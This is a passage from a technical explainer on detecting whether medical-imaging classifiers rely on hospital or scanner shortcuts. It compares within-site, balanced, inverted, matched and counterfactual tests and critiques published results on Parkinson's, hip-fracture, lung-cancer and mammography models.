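On these figures, half of the association passed through the guessed centre and about a quarter through the guessed scanner. These shares don't measure reliance on the site, because the guesses came from the disease classifier's own features. If signs of Parkinson's in a scan push the guess towards centres with many Parkinson's patients, then real disease evidence also passes through the guessed centre, and a classifier that made no use of the site could produce a similar result. The study shows that information about the site was available and linked to the diagnosis, which makes reliance plausible, but it doesn't show how large the reliance was.

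### Comparing scores within and between hospitals

The within-site AUC can't detect a constant offset. In the worked example, it is 0.76 with or without one. But if it falls after a remedy is applied, the remedy probably removed some disease information. The within-site AUC can also be too high when departments within the hospital differ in prevalence and in how their images look, as at Mount Sinai.

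The developer can find an offset by comparing the average score of healthy images at each hospital, which is 2 at A and 0 at B in the example. The comparison should use log-odds, because a large difference in log-odds can be a small difference in probability when the probabilities are near zero. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a score of 0.1% raises it only to 0.7%.

This test is precise because healthy images are plentiful. If a fifth of the running example is held out for testing, the test set has 1,400 healthy images from A and 1,940 from B, and the gap between their averages has a standard error of 0.035. The within-site AUC at B is less precise because it depends on 60 diseased images. An estimate of 0.76 is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction.

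A gap between hospitals in the scores of patients labelled healthy may have nothing to do with the scanner, because these patients differ between hospitals and another illness can raise their scores. A network trained at only one hospital provides a comparison. It cannot have learned how prevalence differs between hospitals, so any gap in its scores must have another cause, such as differences between the patients or the scanner's direct effect on the image. If the pooled network's gap is much larger, relative to the spread of scores within a hospital, that network has probably learned the association between site and label.

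Equal averages can also hide differences. A model may raise the scores of some of A's healthy images and lower those of others, or it may change only the scores of diseased images. If the remedy penalised the gap in average scores, as one of the penalties that Kina and Petersen tested did, a small gap shows only that the training met its objective.

### Changing the mix of hospitals in the test set

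A balanced or inverted test set shows how much the site affects the ranking. The developer can get either result without new images by calculating the AUC for each of the four kinds of pair, then weighting these AUCs by how often each kind would occur in the chosen test set. A site shortcut raises the AUC on a test set with the same association between site and disease as the training data, as in the engineered cohorts from Mount Sinai and NIH, and lowers it on an inverted one.

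The balanced AUC averages two effects that partly cancel. In the example, the offset raises the AUC to 0.98 for one kind of cross-site pair and lowers it to 0.24 for the other, so the average is 0.61. A developer should therefore report the AUC for each kind of pair. The inverted set makes the fault much more obvious because most of its cross-site pairs are the kind the model usually ranks wrongly.

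Both tests depend heavily on the rarest group, B's diseased images. These images appear in half of the balanced pairs and 91% of the inverted ones, but there may be only 60 such images, so an unusual batch of cases could change the result substantially.

A low inverted AUC can have several causes. The model may have learned the hospitals' prevalences, it may respond to brightness that both the disease and A's scanner increase, or B's cases may be milder. To narrow these down, the developer can subtract each hospital's average score for healthy images from all of that hospital's scores, then recalculate the AUC. In the example, this raises the balanced AUC from 0.69 to 0.76, so a constant offset explains the whole loss. If the AUC recovers only partly, the hospital must affect the ranking in some other way, or the cases must differ.

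An inverted AUC clearly higher than the confounded AUC suggests that the remedy overcorrected and the model now scores patients from the high-prevalence hospital too low. Kina and Petersen found this kind of reversal with chest drains in their recalibrated foundation models.

### Matching patients and procedures

A balanced test set equalises prevalence but leaves other differences between the patients. A matched test set also equalises recorded characteristics. Badgeley and colleagues used matching in 2019 to examine a hip-fracture classifier. They used a network pretrained on everyday photographs to extract features from 17,587 hip X-rays, 572 of which showed a fracture, and trained a logistic regression on those features.

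The researchers kept all 207 fracture images in the test data and changed only the comparison group. They first drew comparison images at random, then chose images from patients who matched the fracture patients on more and more variables. There were five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, such as the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

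| Comparison group | AUC | Fractures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images without a fracture | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| Random selection | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.53 | 74% | 63% |

The last AUC is 0.52 in the paper's text and 0.53 in its table. Both 95% confidence intervals include 0.5, so the classifier may have done no better than chance. It still detected about three quarters of the fractures, because the fracture images and the cut-off had hardly changed, but it now flagged 63% of the patients without a fracture. It apparently gave high scores to people whose age, symptoms and care resembled those of fracture patients.

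The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, well above the 0.78 from the image alone. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction. The image was also enough to identify the scanner model perfectly, so the classifier could reduce its training error by using hospital information in the image as a shortcut.

This is strong evidence that the classifier depended on the matched variables, but it doesn't separate the effects of the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. Matching may also have made the task itself harder. A patient without a fracture whose doctor ordered an urgent X-ray after a fall may have arthritis or an old injury that looks more like a fracture. In that case, some of the drop would not be due to shortcuts. The result is also less certain because the fully matched set contained 411 images from only 186 patients.

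The researchers repeated the test on a much better hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched comparison images. They had fewer variables to match on, so an unrecorded shortcut could have remained after matching. Still, the contrast between the two models is consistent with the theory that a shortcut adds little when the evidence of disease is strong.

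Matching can account only for recorded variables. If a hospital stores its images with an unusual compression setting and no variable records this, the matched set will contain the same shortcut as the original.

### Changing the site while keeping the patient

The most direct test of reliance is to change only the site signature and see whether the model's score changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this for one visible part of the signature when they tested their COVID-19 models by swapping the left–right markers between two chest X-rays. The swap doesn't test for reliance on noise, contrast or anything else that spreads across the image.

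A generative model can attempt the whole change. In general, the method has three steps:

1. Train a model of how site, sex, diagnosis and individual variation together produce an image or its features.
2. For each patient, use the model to estimate the individual variation.
3. Change or remove the site, keep everything else, generate the new features and pass them to the original disease classifier.

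Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied a test of this kind to a Parkinson's classifier in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*. Several of them had worked on the 2024 study, and they note that tests like the retrained layer in that study show only that an attribute is present. They used brain scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 with Parkinson's and 409 without.

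Removing the site from the features that feed the classifier's last layer lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing sex changed it by only 0.004. The researchers conclude that the classifier used the site as a shortcut and did not use sex. Together with the 2024 results, this illustrates why decodability is a poor guide to whether a network uses the information. The earlier Parkinson's network also contained some information about sex, but sex had no link to the diagnosis in its training data, so using it would not have improved the predictions.

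The nine-point drop in AUC accurately measures reliance on the shortcut only if the generative model removed the site and left the disease evidence alone. That is hard to guarantee when site and diagnosis are correlated. Luu and Tuchinov's erasure experiment shows that removing the source can also remove content, and losing disease information would lower the AUC too. The small change after removing sex shows that the procedure doesn't always damage the classifier, but sex may have been easier to separate from the diagnosis than the site was.

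If the site contributed only a constant offset, and removal eliminated that offset and nothing else, the AUC after removal should be close to the average AUC within the nine sites. If it is clearly lower, removal probably also eliminated evidence of disease.

Scanning the same people at several hospitals avoids the need for a generative model. Luu and Tuchinov describe a study by Navarro-González and colleagues, who scanned the same 20 people on eight scanners. Networks trained with anatomical or age labels produced consistent features across scanners, unlike networks trained without them. A developer could run a disease classifier on scans like these and measure how much each person's score changes between scanners. Twenty volunteers would be enough to detect a large difference, but scans of healthy volunteers cannot show how a scanner changes the appearance of diseased tissue.

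### Adding one type of cancer from a new centre

Another test is to change the training data and see how the model's errors change. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, did this with slides of two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They first trained a network without slides from one centre and measured its errors on that centre's slides. Then they added the centre's slides of one cancer type to the training data, trained again, and repeated the test.

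Adding training slides of only one type from a laboratory should not make a network worse at the other type if it uses only the tissue, but a network that recognises the laboratory may learn that slides from there always show the added type.

The researchers tried three network designs and five arrangements of centres, leaving out each cancer type in turn. In all 30 comparisons, the network made more errors on the omitted type after the addition. Averaged over five runs, the error rate rose by 7 to 57 percentage points, with a mean of about 27. For slides from Johns Hopkins, one network's error rate on the omitted type rose from 14% to 71%.

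Their summary measure, the Deceptive Signal, is

$$S=\left(E^{\text{after}}_{\text{omitted}}-E^{\text{before}}_{\text{omitted}}\right)-\left(E^{\text{after}}_{\text{added}}-E^{\text{before}}_{\text{added}}\right),$$

where $E$ is the error rate for each type at the chosen centre. It can range from −2 to 2. The second bracket makes $S$ harder to interpret, because a network that learns something genuine from the added slides will also make fewer errors on that type, and this raises $S$. The change in errors on the omitted type is the clearer result.

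The published values of $S$ also need care. The highest average, 1.15 for ResNet, does not follow from the error rates given with it, which yield 0.37. In the paper's worked example, the error rate rises from 19% to 77%, a much larger increase than the average of 63% to 70% listed for the same setting. The average for the other cancer type, 10% to 57%, is much closer to the example, so the names of the two types may be swapped in the paper's summary.

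Part of the increase could also come from a change in the overall mix of training slides. The other centres supplied both types in equal numbers, so adding slides of one type made that type more common overall. This alone would make a network choose it more often at every centre. Adding the same number of slides of that type from one of the existing centres would show how much of the increase comes from this change.

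The test also uses the most extreme association between site and label, in which a centre supplies only one label. It shows how readily a network design and training method pick up a site shortcut, but not how much a finished model trained on a milder association relies on one. A developer could still use it to compare remedies by training with and without each one and checking whether errors on the omitted type still rise.

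### What an outside hospital adds

Testing at an outside hospital is the only test here that covers scanners and patients the developer did not have. A good AUC there is some evidence against a site offset that varies among the hospital's patients. For example, if half of Hospital C's images, chosen at random, looked like A's and half like B's, the AUC would fall to 0.69. But the AUC cannot reveal an offset that is the same for all the hospital's patients, so the developer also has to report the false-alarm and detection rates at the original cut-off and compare predicted risks with actual ones.

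A poor AUC on outside data doesn't prove reliance on the hospital either. Luu and Tuchinov trained classifiers to recognise the MRI sequence in 16 datasets and tested them on the seventeenth. Balanced accuracy was 0.84 to 0.97 within single datasets, but averaged only 0.44 to 0.72 on an unseen dataset with several sequences.

To find out why, they subtracted each dataset's average features, including the new dataset's. This would have restored the accuracy if the datasets had differed only by a constant shift, but it made no significant difference. The differences between sequences pointed in different directions in feature space from one dataset to the next, and the classifiers worked best where the directions agreed (a correlation of 0.60). When they predicted sex instead, subtracting the averages raised accuracy for the simplest features from 0.51 to 0.61, so a shift explained part of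 that failure. A disease classifier could fail at a new hospital for the same reason, even if it never used the hospital as a shortcut.

Results pooled over several hospitals are harder to interpret. Germani and colleagues found in 2025 that classifiers trained on a single mammography collection had an average F1 score of 0.73 for diagnosis on held-out scans from that collection, but only 0.32 on scans from the others. A classifier trained on all the collections together scored 0.65. Every collection in its test data had also supplied training data, so the fairer comparison is with 0.73, and the score doesn't show that pooling taught the classifier to generalise. A classifier that had learned the peculiarities of each collection separately might be expected to score about the same.

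The same group returned to the problem in *When multi-institutional dataset aggregation masks shortcut-like behavior in foundation models for medical imaging* (2026). According to Luu and Tuchinov, the group found that classifiers trained on ten pooled mammography datasets failed in different ways across the datasets, with different error rates, confidence and calibration. Averaging over the datasets would hide these differences.

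Pooling can hide failures even when all the test data are new. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) examined the common finding that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, which many researchers take as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. It found that this pattern often comes from mixing different kinds of unfamiliar data and breaks down in coherent subsets. Pooling outside hospitals can also bring back the cross-site pairs on which the shortcut improves the score, if one of those hospitals resembles A and has a high prevalence. For both reasons, results should be reported separately for each outside hospital.

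### Reading the results together

Before running the tests, the developer should decide how large an effect would matter. A gap of 0.2 in the log-odds of healthy images changes the odds by about 22%, which may be tolerable for ordering a reading list but not for ruling out a cancer. A nonsignificant result is reassuring only if the test could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The table assumes that the estimates are precise enough to compare.

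| Pattern of results | Verdict it allows |
|---|---|
| Site is decodable, but healthy scores match across hospitals and the confounded, balanced and inverted AUCs agree | The site is present in the features, with no sign that the model uses it. |
| The probe cannot find the site, but healthy scores differ between hospitals | The site may still affect the score, or the patients may differ. A matched test set or repeat scans of the same people can help to decide. |
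| Within-site AUC is good, the inverted AUC is much lower, and subtracting each hospital's healthy average closes the gap | The model detects the disease but adds an offset for the hospital. Adjusting the scores may be enough. |
| Confounded AUC is high, but within-site and outside AUCs are both low | The model has learned little about the disease, and adjusting its scores cannot repair it. |
| After a remedy, the inverted AUC rises to meet the within-site AUC, but the within-site AUC has fallen | The remedy reduced reliance and removed disease information too. |
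| Inverted AUC is clearly above the confounded AUC | The remedy probably overcorrected, unless the disease is easier to see in the misaligned cases. |
| AUC drops to about 0.5 on a matched test set | The matched variables account for most of the performance, unless the matched healthy images are much harder to read. |
| Removing the site counterfactually lowers the AUC to about the within-site level | The model used the site, and the removal probably left the disease evidence intact. |
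| Outside AUC is good, but the false-alarm rate at the original cut-off is far from the expected one | The scores are shifted at that hospital. A site offset is one possible cause. |
| Outside AUC is poor, but the inverted AUC at the training hospitals is good | Something else about the new hospital is probably to blame, such as its scanners or how the disease appears there. |
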